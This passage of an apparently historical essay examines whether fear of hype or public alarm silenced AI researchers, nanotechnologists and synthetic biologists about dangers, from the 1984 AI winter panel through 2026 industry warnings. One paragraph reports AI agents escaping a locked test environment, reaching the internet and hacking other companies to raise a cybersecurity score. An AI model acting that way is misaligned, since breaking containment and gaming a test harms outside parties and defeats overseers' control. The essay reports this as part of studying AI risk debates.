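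*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel that McDermott chaired at the 1984 annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, at the height of the boom. McDermott spoke of a "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than a few years. He described a worst case in which the military's vehicles failed, the start-ups collapsed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He called this an "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. He thought it unlikely, but most of it happened within five years.

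The panelists discussed promises and funding at length. Roger Schank of Yale recalled a colleague telling him ten years earlier that he was promising too much, and admitted that the colleague had been right. Schank now feared that companies with untrained AI groups would be disappointed and complain to senior officials. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State said he used to get "really scared" when AI people talked about cloning the human mind, because he thought they were mistaking big theories for strong ones.

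Even in a session about the coming AI winter, an important researcher and an important funder thought people were exaggerating the risk that disappointment would reduce funding. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built XCON, argued that customers with false expectations would simply become better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, when asked about an earlier speech-recognition program that the agency had cut back, put the chances of that happening again at "nil".

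Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at Science magazine, was the only panelist who pressed the others to discuss harm. He told them that the public's fears were as strong as its expectations, and urged them to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue". He meant unemployment, invasion of privacy and governments that might use language programs to monitor telephone calls. He compared AI researchers to physicists, whom people expect to care about arms control. No later speaker took up his suggestion.

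The panel is strong evidence that researchers worried about excessive promises, but it shows at most that they were less interested in danger. Drew McDermott had asked the panel about expectations and funding, so the others may just have been answering his questions, and nobody said that discussing harm would sound like hype. People also discussed AI's effects on society in those years. Nilsson had written optimistically about them, and a critic replied in print that he had overlooked pollution and the depletion of minerals.

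Some people were already avoiding the word AI. An audience member from a large company told the panel, "We're trying to drop the term 'AI'", and said the company was also replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" to manage expectations. Haigh noted in Communications of the ACM that "expert systems" had itself been a less controversial name for AI. The British research council returned to the field in 1982 under the name "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". According to a University of Washington history cited in Popular Science, researchers had to disguise AI programs under names such as "informatics" and "machine learning" to keep their funding.

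But people also change labels for reasons unrelated to money. Haigh argued that neural network researchers called their work machine learning or pattern recognition because the mainstream had redefined AI to exclude them. In his reply to Lighthill, the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham called AI a "rather pernicious label" and wanted people to forget it because it covered too many unrelated activities. John McCarthy coined the name "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid another label. In a 2023 talk, *Artificial intelligence*, Haigh quoted McCarthy, who had wanted to avoid being associated with cybernetics and having to accept Norbert Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

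Researchers who stopped using the word AI could still make the same promises. Feigenbaum claimed that an expert system with a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal a highly skilled professional. But a new name may have made some questions less likely to come up, since a group that describes its work as pattern recognition has little occasion to ask what would happen if it built a mind.

Researchers also narrowed their aims, a change Krueger later emphasized. Nilsson wrote that during the 1970s AI turned from general problem-solvers to programs with expertise in one subject, partly because general systems were very hard to build. Lighthill had also noticed that programs succeeded when their builders supplied detailed knowledge of a particular problem. A sensible researcher would therefore have narrowed their aims even with secure funding.

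Money also drew researchers to narrow work when funding was plentiful. Schank complained in 1984 that researchers were leaving hard scientific problems for start-ups and applied projects, and that the field's expectations had become too low. Yet in the same period Doug Lenat persuaded an industrial consortium to pay for an ambitious project, Cyc, which was meant to acquire enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. The narrowing shows that most researchers stopped promising general intelligence, at least for the near future, but not that they were hiding a belief in it.

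### Did the cuts silence anyone?

Forecasts of human-level AI became rarer. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 published forecasts and found only three made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The collection may be missing others, but histories of the field describe the same change. Muehlhauser concluded that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the failure of earlier predictions.

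That supports the claim that researchers became wary of large promises, but it's weaker evidence that funding cuts made them wary. The change began while membership of the ACM's AI group was growing quickly. It continued through the early 1980s, when DARPA had more research money than researchers to spend it on, according to an official whom Schank quoted. Failed predictions alone could have made researchers wary, and they also gave researchers an honest reason to change their minds about how soon human-level AI would arrive.

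South Korea might provide a better test. Haigh noted that AI funding and publications there rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, while American researchers went through their winter. If the winter silenced people, Korean researchers should have remained more willing to speculate about human-level AI than their American colleagues. If both groups became equally cautious, the difficulty of the problem would be a better explanation.

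There is even less evidence that the cuts discouraged talk of danger. Judging by Good's complaint of 1965, talk of superhuman machines was already rare before the cuts, so it could not have declined much. The record from these decades includes no AI researcher who voiced worry about superhuman machines and then stopped after the cuts. The cuts may have helped keep researchers from raising the question later, by making general intelligence an embarrassing subject, but that is a smaller effect than Krueger's history suggests.

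Meanwhile, other people took up the subject. Eighteen of the 65 forecasts that Muehlhauser examined came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s. Many of them met on mailing lists about topics such as transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits. By the time they brought the question back to AI researchers, it was associated with a group that scientists worried about their reputations might want to avoid, whatever the merits of the arguments.

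## How did AI researchers respond when the risks became a public issue?

By 2008 futurists and novelists had won a large audience for the idea that machines would soon outstrip people. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), appointed a panel to study AI's long-term future. The association had also hosted McDermott's 1984 panel on the AI winter. Horvitz explained in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement", because technology enthusiasts were growing louder and other people were very worried.

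### The AAAI panel

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell and Oren Etzioni. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of superhuman machines, was not a member. AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures" and consider whether the field needed guidelines or policies to constrain autonomous systems.

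The panel's members talked by email and telephone for several months. In February 2009 most of them met in private at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of genetic engineering. Horvitz and Selman played down the comparison with the 1975 meeting in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). The biologists had needed to deal urgently with a fast-moving technology, whereas AI researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

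The panelists were skeptical of an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent machines. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to teach people about AI's promise and turn their attention to shorter-term problems. Two other groups worked on such problems, including how criminals might use AI to improve computer viruses and who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake.

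Some panelists also called for research to define an intelligence explosion more precisely and to find out how likely it was. That was sensible, but it fits poorly with the advice to assure the public that an explosion was unlikely, because the reassurance would have come before the research.

Horvitz and Selman described Kurzweil's utopia and the robot catastrophes in movies as equally radical, while predicting great benefits for healthcare, transportation and education. Fear of overpromising would lead researchers to write this way. There are also signs of concern about public alarm. Paul Berg, who had organized the 1975 meeting, told the Times that scientists should engage the public before opposition hardened, as it had over genetically modified food. But researchers who found the forecasts implausible would also have written Horvitz and Selman's report.

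Selman later gave some evidence that the panelists did find them implausible. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years afterward, he recalled a general feeling that the field needed careful study but no urgent action. The panelists had felt that the warnings coming from outside AI were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Selman did not mention any worry about how their own warnings would sound.

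He added that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because computers were finally learning to see and hear after more than fifty years of effort. This suggests that researchers had not been hiding their concern in 2009, since he would then probably have described them finding the courage to speak rather than responding to new evidence. But his slides describe only the general mood, and a worried minority could have kept quiet. Mitchell, for one, told the Times that the meeting had made him want to be "more outspoken", though mainly about the vast amounts of personal data that companies were collecting.

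### The argument about funding

After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warned publicly about AI, and thousands of AI researchers endorsed open letters on making it beneficial and banning autonomous weapons. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that promotes technological innovation, responded with ridicule. It gave an annual "Luddite Award" to what it considered the worst enemies of innovation. In December 2015 its ten nominees included "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, who won with 27% of the public vote.

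ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, argued most explicitly that talk of danger costs a field money. Gizmodo Australia quoted him warning that a continued negative campaign "could potentially dry up funding for AI research", except for money to control AI rather than enable it. When ITIF announced the award in January 2016, he said that doomsday scenarios were likely to erode support for research because they spook policymakers and the public.

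Atkinson also thought the danger was remote, "more like a century than a decade" away, so he was not asking anyone to hide a threat he believed in. But his point about funding would hold even if the danger were near. Policymakers who hear that AI may be catastrophic might cut its budget whether or not the warning is correct, and a correct warning might frighten them more. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has a reason to suppress good warnings as well as bad ones.

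Stuart Russell and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark complained in their reply, *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015), that Atkinson seemed to want researchers to hide risks to humanity rather than put any funding at risk. They pointed out that biology and chemistry had flourished after scientists in those fields supported bans on biological and chemical weapons. They also thought Atkinson had misjudged what would frighten the public, because an accident caused by a badly controlled system could damage confidence in AI far more than research on how to prevent one.

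Recent investment also supported their position. AI attracted more money than ever during the two years when the debate intensified, including a billion-dollar commitment to OpenAI, which Musk had helped found. Musk had also given $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. AI funding might have grown even faster without the warnings, but it showed no sign of collapsing.

Atkinson ran a think tank and had no AI laboratory to protect, so his remarks show only that researchers could have heard the funding argument. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) contains the one report of researchers using it themselves. Yampolskiy described a paper on malevolent AI, meaning AI deliberately designed to do harm, and wrote that some senior researchers had contacted its writers with concerns about how such a publication might affect the development and funding of AI research.

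This account comes from one party, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety and compares some skeptics of AI risk to people who deny climate change. He did not name the senior researchers, quote them or explain how strongly they had put their concern. They may have thought the paper was irresponsible for other reasons, since instructions for building a harmful machine could help someone build one. Still, if his account is right, these researchers worried that talk of danger would cost AI its funding, and they tried to influence colleagues because of that worry.

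Yampolskiy also classified 35 objections to concern about AI. One, which he called "Keep it Quiet", is that public discussion could bring regulation, endanger funding or set off another AI winter. Nearly all the others are reasons to think the danger is unreal, distant, manageable or less important than something else. The classification doesn't show how many people held each view.

### What the skeptics argued

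Most prominent skeptics of the time gave reasons of this ordinary kind. Ng compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, meaning that the problem was too far off to work on. Yann LeCun argued that evolution gave people their desires for self-preservation and power, and that machines would lack them unless engineers built them in. He thought a robot that destroyed everything in its path to fetch a cup of coffee would require brilliant engineers who were too stupid to add obvious safeguards. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding that it was causing problems for people.

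Russell answered each of them. When to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive, and nobody would wait until 2068 to prepare for an asteroid due in 2069. His argument that a machine would resist being switched off just to reach its objective also answers LeCun, because the argument doesn't assume an instinct for self-preservation. And a machine may understand that people object to what it is doing, yet carry on because its objective gives no weight to their objections.

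These are good replies, particularly the second. But people can sincerely make weak arguments, so a weak argument is poor evidence that someone is hiding a fear. The skeptics were also closer to their opponents than the quarrel suggested. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, reported the blogger Scott Alexander's finding that both camps opposed panic and bans and wanted a few bright people to start working on the problem. She concluded that AI researchers agreed that "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good".

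In 2016 Etzioni, who by then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published a survey of AI researchers in MIT Technology Review, under a headline denying that experts considered superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He had asked the researchers only when they expected superintelligence, and 67.5% of them chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni described that as beyond the foreseeable horizon and inferred that few of them saw a threat.

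In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had himself chosen "more than 25 years" in the survey, though he was plainly worried. A researcher who expected superintelligence in forty years would have given the same answer whether they dreaded it or looked forward to it. Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom, whose surveys Etzioni had criticized, had asked leading researchers about harm, and that more than half of those who replied saw a substantial chance of a bad outcome.

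Dafoe and Russell were clearly right on this point. Etzioni also complained that "doom-and-gloom predictions" often ignored what AI could do to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this to telling nuclear engineers not to mention meltdowns because electricity might become cheap. In his published response, Etzioni did not defend his inference from the survey. He apologized for quoting an anonymous researcher who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that he, Dafoe and Russell all agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

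Etzioni evidently disliked the publicity about AI risk and may have worried about its effect on the field. But he had sat on the AAAI panel, which was skeptical in 2009, and he argued for the same position under his own name seven years later. This suggests his skepticism was sincere, since he could have said nothing if he had thought the danger was real and wanted to avoid the subject.

Russell suspected AI100 of tribalism. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traced the group's origin to the same AAAI study, whose panelists had said in 2009 that superhuman machines were unlikely to cause catastrophe. AI100 later went further and denied that such machines were even possible. Russell noted that its report gave no argument for this, and asked what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

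The timing is the best evidence for Russell's suspicion of tribalism. The denial became stronger while the technology was improving quickly and, by Selman's account, many researchers were becoming more concerned. But the AI100 report contrasted real AI with the robots "in the movies", and Russell read that remark as a claim that human-level AI was impossible. It may have been a careless attempt to reassure readers. Russell offered tribalism as a guess, and quoted nobody who had worked on the report.

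### The companies start to warn

In 2009 most of the people warning about superhuman AI were outsiders, but by 2023 they included the people building it. That year the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. According to the center's AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people endorsed the call, including five Nobel laureates.

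Some people who took the risks seriously still worried about how warnings sounded. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wrote that sensational voices had dominated the discussion in 2023 and 2024. He said they had used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which made a backlash inevitable. He proposed discussing the dangers more soberly, which suggests that a fear of hype can change how people give warnings without stopping them from doing so.

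The subject became hard to avoid in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the incident had shaken even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who paused the company's model training. The agents had behaved much as Russell predicted a machine pursuing a fixed objective would, and the safeguards LeCun considered obvious had not stopped them.

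A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and could then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They added that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to do so if it became necessary.

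The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. A joint statement counters pluralistic ignorance because researchers who have privately wondered whether colleagues share a concern can see who signed. One signature among more than a thousand also attracts less ridicule than a lone warning.

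A moderate request is also easier to sign. Laura Weidinger, another signatory, began her comment with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity". Someone who disliked hype could use that kind of conditional to endorse a precaution without endorsing a forecast.

The most valuable researchers had less to fear from their employers than a young academic has from a grant committee. In October, *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) described a small group of elite scientists at OpenAI and other companies who spoke out online and repeatedly clashed with company strategy. Some were among the most highly paid and sought-after scientists in the world, and the companies could not build better models without people like them. Less sought-after colleagues may have been less free to speak.

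### Suspicions of self-interest

In September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. Since then AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had escaped. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had kept informing the public about risks "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture".

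Regulatory capture is the process by which companies bend regulation to their own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Alleging it implies that people who warn about AI are acting deliberately, whereas the accusations that Yampolskiy had collected in 2021 implied that they had lost touch with reality. Those critics had called people worried about AI "crazy" and "paranoid" and dismissed their concerns as "Terminator-like fantasies" and a "nerd Apocalypse".

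At the end of November, Amodei gave his critics a detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the general pace of development. He still opposed stopping or pausing AI because he thought that it would bring great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that two of the stricter provisions would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one and let the government block training or releases. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people.

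David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and evaluators cost about the same however much a company earns, so they are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if those labs sell a single family of models. The burden would be much heavier for the many businesses that make small, specialized models. VandeHei and Allen noted that safety advocates worry about small models too, since people can download some of them and remove their safeguards.

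If a law burdens small companies more than large ones, that is a real objection to it, but it doesn't show that the law's supporters are insincere about the danger. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that he believed Amodei meant what he said in September, but he considered Amodei's plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Anthropic was then winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf remarked that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

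In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defended the warnings against theories that companies issue them to make their products seem powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to secure favorable regulation. He replied that experts without ties to the companies are just as concerned, and that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. The second point is strong evidence that these leaders did not invent the danger to sell a product. It has less force against Karpf, because someone who sincerely fears a danger may still prefer the remedy that suits their company.

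Actions that cost money are more informative than further statements. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks had told the companies to slow down by themselves, and that he wanted legal liability rather than government approval to discipline them. Anthropic did postpone the initial training of its next model by six weeks. That is a real sacrifice in a race, though a small one beside the dangers Amodei described. He and the July signatories would answer that a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

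The suspicion that people warn about AI out of self-interest is not entirely new, since "opportunism" was already among the accusations on Yampolskiy's list. Some people still dismiss the warnings as fantasy. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quoted Sacks in September as saying, "I think this is becoming a panic". The biggest change is that the people who build the most advanced AI now give warnings. They can be accused of protecting a trillion-dollar business, as an academic in 2009 could not, but it would be strange to say they learned about AI from the movies.

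*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that even pro-AI officials and lawmakers wished AI leaders would stop talking about catastrophe and just build safe products. Senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei in a letter about his "panic-inducing commentary". But the same month, an administration official accused Anthropic of "hiding the ball" because it had been slow to disclose incidents in which its models affected government websites.

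More insiders warned the public in 2026 than ever before, even though AI companies were raising enormous sums and critics could readily explain any alarming remark as hype. This suggests that fear of hype is not a powerful cause of silence. The insiders had stronger evidence than the researchers of 2009 and many more colleagues on their side, which seems to have mattered more than the accusations. University researchers with no stake in an AI company are in a less comfortable position. They are hard to accuse of regulatory capture, but a critic of "criti-hype" can still say they are giving the companies free advertising.

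## Did fear of public alarm shape what nanotechnologists and synthetic biologists said?

Two leading advocates of nanotechnology argued in print over whether one of them was frightening the public, twelve years before Robert Atkinson warned that alarmism could cut off funding for AI research. Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter on the scale of atoms and molecules. K. Eric Drexler popularized it in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he imagined "assemblers", devices that would put molecules together with atomic precision and could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) summarizes the book's hopes as manufacturing without pollution, something close to immortality, and colonies across the solar system. But Drexler also wrote that self-copying assemblers would "pose basic threats to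 people and to life on Earth". He thought the technology was inevitable and wanted society to prepare for it.

A much larger audience learned of the danger in April 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002. By then most people who called themselves nanotechnologists were working on more ordinary things, such as new materials, and the US government had begun a National Nanotechnology Initiative to fund them. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, had spent a decade campaigning for such a program. In 2001 he argued in Scientific American that assemblers were impossible.

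### Chemistry or funding?

Smalley argued that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control a chemical reaction, because it would have to hold every atom involved. He thought the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied in an open letter that his assemblers had no fingers. They would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, much as enzymes do, and the atoms would stay bonded to their neighbors without anything holding them.

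Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. He argued that known enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon. Enzyme-like chemistry without water, he said, had eluded chemists for centuries. Drexler answered that he meant a factory with computers, conveyors and positioning arms rather than a cell, and that controlling the position of molecules would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one.

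These are real objections, and their merit doesn't depend on whether Smalley ever applied for a grant. He read *Engines of Creation* with fascination in 1991 and credited it with starting his own work in the field, so he was not hostile to Drexler from the beginning. According to *The New Atlantis*, a journal that covers technology and society, the two men had talked past each other and nobody had yet sustained a scientific case against Drexler.

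Smalley also cared about public support. Drexler quoted him as saying that "we should not let this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream scare us away from nanotechnology" and that the national initiative should go forward. Drexler concluded that Smalley feared for research funding, and Smalley did not address this charge in either of his two replies. Baum also reported that Smalley believed talk of danger threatened public support for the field. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler cofounded, went further and said Smalley attacked assemblers because he feared for government funding, but this is an opponent's guess about his motives.

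Smalley ended the exchange by describing a recent talk he had given to about 700 school students near Houston, who had been invited to write essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek". Nearly half of the students who wrote the 30 best essays assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of those students were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. The story has no bearing on whether assemblers can work, but Smalley seems to have been sincere, and if he was right about the chemistry, the children's fears were unfounded.

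His objection was therefore both technical and protective, and the two motives would have reinforced each other. He considered the benefits of nanotechnology almost limitless but insisted that its most frightening danger was impossible. That fits a fear of public alarm better than a fear of overpromising. But a chemist with neither fear would have said the same things if he believed in carbon nanotubes and not in assemblers.

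Drexler used the danger to argue for an engineering program. He said that the risk of abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies imperative, and that failing to develop the technology would amount to unilateral disarmament. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings can only reduce a field's funding.

Neither man was silent, though their colleagues may have been. In *Nanotechnology*, Drexler (2004) accused the leaders of a "funding coalition" of redefining the field to exclude assemblers, partly because they feared that public concern would interfere with research funding. Like the new names that AI researchers gave their work, a new definition can keep people quiet without making any of them afraid. But Drexler was accusing people who had excluded his own ideas, and a funder who simply agreed with Smalley would also have excluded assemblers.

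### Nanophobia-phobia

Other scientists shared Smalley's worry about the public. Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) reported growing concern among scientists about a backlash. It said their nightmare was that pressure groups would lead the public to reject nanotechnology as it had rejected genetically modified (GM) food in Britain and elsewhere.

Arie Rip, a philosopher of science and technology at the University of Twente, doubted that the public was so frightened. In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), he examined the generalizations that people in the field used to decide what to do next. He called them folk theories because they were based on some experience but nobody had checked them systematically. One was that the public greets every new technology with "wow" and later turns to "yuck". The standard example was genetically modified organisms, but Rip thought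 this was an inaccurate account of what had happened with them.

Rip called the resulting attitude "nanophobia-phobia", a phobia about a public phobia. According to *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a post on the physicist Richard Jones's blog, his most telling example was insiders' widespread fear that a film of *Prey* would set off a major backlash. Yet the limited data Rip had seen suggested that the public appreciated nanotechnology more than it worried about it. Physics Today's *The larger world of nano* likewise reported that nanoscientists and policymakers misjudged public attitudes in the United States and Europe.

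This resembles the pluralistic ignorance that can arise among worried researchers, except that here the scientists misjudged the public instead of each other. Here too, silence can prolong the mistake, because a scientist who never raises the danger with the public doesn't find out how calmly people might take it.

Rip also noticed that nanotechnologists disagreed about whether exaggeration was acceptable or even necessary. He thought European advocates made much more modest claims than American ones and might be better placed if the bubble burst. Fear of overpromising may therefore have affected the Europeans' forecasts, separately from any fear of causing panic.

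### Synbiophobia-phobia

Claire Marris, then at King's College London, found a similar attitude in synthetic biology and named it "synbiophobia-phobia". *The Construction of Imaginaries of the Public as a Threat* (Marris, 2015) draws on her five years in the field, working alongside scientists and sitting on advisory committees.

Marris's best evidence is a 2009 document in which Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council listed the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats of synthetic biology. The main threat was the public, whose fears "may obstruct research in this field, in a similar fashion to GM". The same document described the field as transformative science that might deliver drugs, food, chemicals and energy. Marris found it incongruous that institutions treated public attitudes as the main obstacle to benefits for the public.

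Marris traced the fear to the deficit model, the assumption that people are uneasy about science because they know too little about it and would view it more favorably if they knew more. Decades of surveys have failed to find such a simple relation between knowledge and support, and researchers who study public attitudes have largely abandoned the model. Marris found that scientists and officials still relied on it, and that they pictured ordinary people as passive and easily swayed by activists, whose views they saw as fixed. The biotechnology company Evolva made a three-minute video in which a scientist explains engineered yeast to a suspicious woman, who ends up willing to keep an open mind.

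The deficit model gives scientists a reason to be careful about discussing danger. If the public cannot judge remote possibilities sensibly, mentioning one is reckless, and a conscientious researcher will leave it out or surround it with reassurance. A researcher who thinks this way need not feel afraid or dishonest, and may consider this caution a public service.

The clearest example is the group that wrote Britain's official plan for the field, *A Synthetic Biology Roadmap for the UK* (2012). Marris and Jane Calvert, another social scientist, joined the group three months after it began meeting. In *Science and Technology Studies in Policy* (2020), they recalled that the members repeatedly discussed the public as a roadblock. The group asked them to write a chapter called "Acceptability". They persuaded it to change the title to "Responsible Research and Innovation" because they wanted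 readers to ask what the research was for and who decided, instead of how to make people accept it.

The final report undid much of this. Someone inserted a prominent subheading, "Public acceptability", above text that argued against treating acceptability as a problem of communication. The summary reduced the chapter to awareness, training and following existing regulations. The group also added the word "continuing" to the chapter's title, because "Responsible Research and Innovation" alone might imply that earlier research had been irresponsible, which would raise public concerns. The change was small, but it is a rare case in which participants recorded that fear of the public altered the wording.

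Marris and Calvert did not think anyone had set out to subvert them. The group had tight deadlines, most members never reviewed the final draft, and those who made the changes probably didn't notice how they had altered the argument. A government official in the group credited the social scientists with changing how his department thought. In July 2013 the science minister held up the roadmap as he announced funding for the field, which came to £126 million.

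The roadmap group worried about public opinion, but it wrote openly about success and promised more than its members could check. The roadmap defined synthetic biology partly by its potential to bring economic growth and jobs. It cited three times a forecast that the global market would reach $10.8 billion by 2016, although the report containing the forecast cost about £3,500 and the members did not receive copies. The roadmap acknowledged that the figure might be inaccurate, but the group had decided that it only needed to be credible, since a credible forecast might fulfill itself.

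Much of this depends on the accounts of two participants whose chapter suffered, and Marris did not count how often scientists expressed the fear. Many of her examples come from funders, academies and companies, so they are better evidence about institutions than about what laboratory biologists were afraid to mention.

### What the public thought

Marris cited an American poll and a British public dialogue to show that the fear was exaggerated. Hart Research Associates' *Awareness & Impressions Of Synthetic Biology* (2013) reports the poll, a telephone survey of 804 adults in January 2013. It found that 61% preferred to let research move forward, while 34% preferred to ban it until people better understood its implications and risks. Nearly half had heard nothing about synthetic biology, and 69% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university scientists to manage the benefits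 and risks of new technology.

However, the question's wording slightly favored the research. As Marris quotes it, the first option was that synthetic biology should move forward "but more research must be done" on its effects, so a cautious person could comfortably choose it. The third of the public who favored a ban is also not negligible. And most respondents disliked two of the three applications the pollsters described, a fertilizer and new food additives.

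Another of the poll's results might worry a nervous scientist more than reassure one. The interviewers asked people to weigh the risks against the benefits, read them a short account of both, and asked again.

| View of synthetic biology | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits will outweigh risks | 18% | 24% |
| Risks will outweigh benefits | 15% | 33% |
| About equal | 40% | 38% |
| Not sure | 27% | 5% |

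Marris rightly took this as further evidence against the deficit model, because people who had learned more did not become more favorable. But the account that interviewers read out included biological weapons, environmental harm and the ethics of creating life. Among people who had barely heard of the field, hearing about its dangers and benefits together raised concern about three times as much as it raised optimism. A scientist who believed that discussing danger makes people more worried could have cited the same table. That scientist would be wrong, however, to assume that worried people want the research stopped, since most of these respondents still wanted it to continue after hearing about the dangers.

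The British research councils chose long public discussions over a poll. *Synthetic Biology Dialogue*, a report by the market research company TNS-BMRB, describes three workshops held in 2010. The company recruited 160 people in London, Newcastle, Edinburgh and North Wales, and 129 attended the last workshop. They discussed the science, its funding and its possible uses for about 14 hours in all. Participants found the field exciting and scary, and their support was conditional. They wanted to know what the research was for, why scientists wanted to do it, what scientists would gain from it, what else it would do, and how scientists knew they were right.

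The public asked these questions about the consequences of success without any scientist having to raise the alarm. Participants also noticed that scientists described their own work as routine while the field was supposed to transform the world. They worried that pressure to publish might lead researchers to focus on the good outcomes and miss the risks.

The research councils' press release announced that most people supported the research, with conditions on how and why it was done. The participants had asked for more openness about who sets the agenda. Marris thought that institutions misread the questions about purpose as a request for scientists to prove their good intentions, and put more pressure on researchers to describe grand benefits to society.

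### What scientists left out in public

Fear of the public did keep synthetic biologists from saying some things publicly. In *Let's get real on synthetic biology*, Marris and Rose (2012) wrote that they routinely heard synthetic biologists discuss the complexities and uncertainties of their research with great subtlety, but that these discussions often disappeared when the same scientists spoke to journalists or took part in official public dialogues. That left the field's most vocal critics to explain the complications.

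Two sociologists who worked with the scientists every day reported this gap between private and public talk, which is what self-censorship would produce. But in public the scientists mostly left out doubts about whether the engineering would work and which goals were worth pursuing. The sociologists' account gives no sign that the scientists privately feared a catastrophe. By leaving out the difficulties, the scientists made success sound nearer than they thought it was. A fear of hype should have the opposite effect.

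Fear of public alarm led to managed communication and bigger promises at least as often as it led to silence. Marris described a vicious circle in which institutions advertise grand benefits and keep quiet about profits, people become suspicious, and the institutions respond by advertising even more benefits.

### The same claim can promise and threaten

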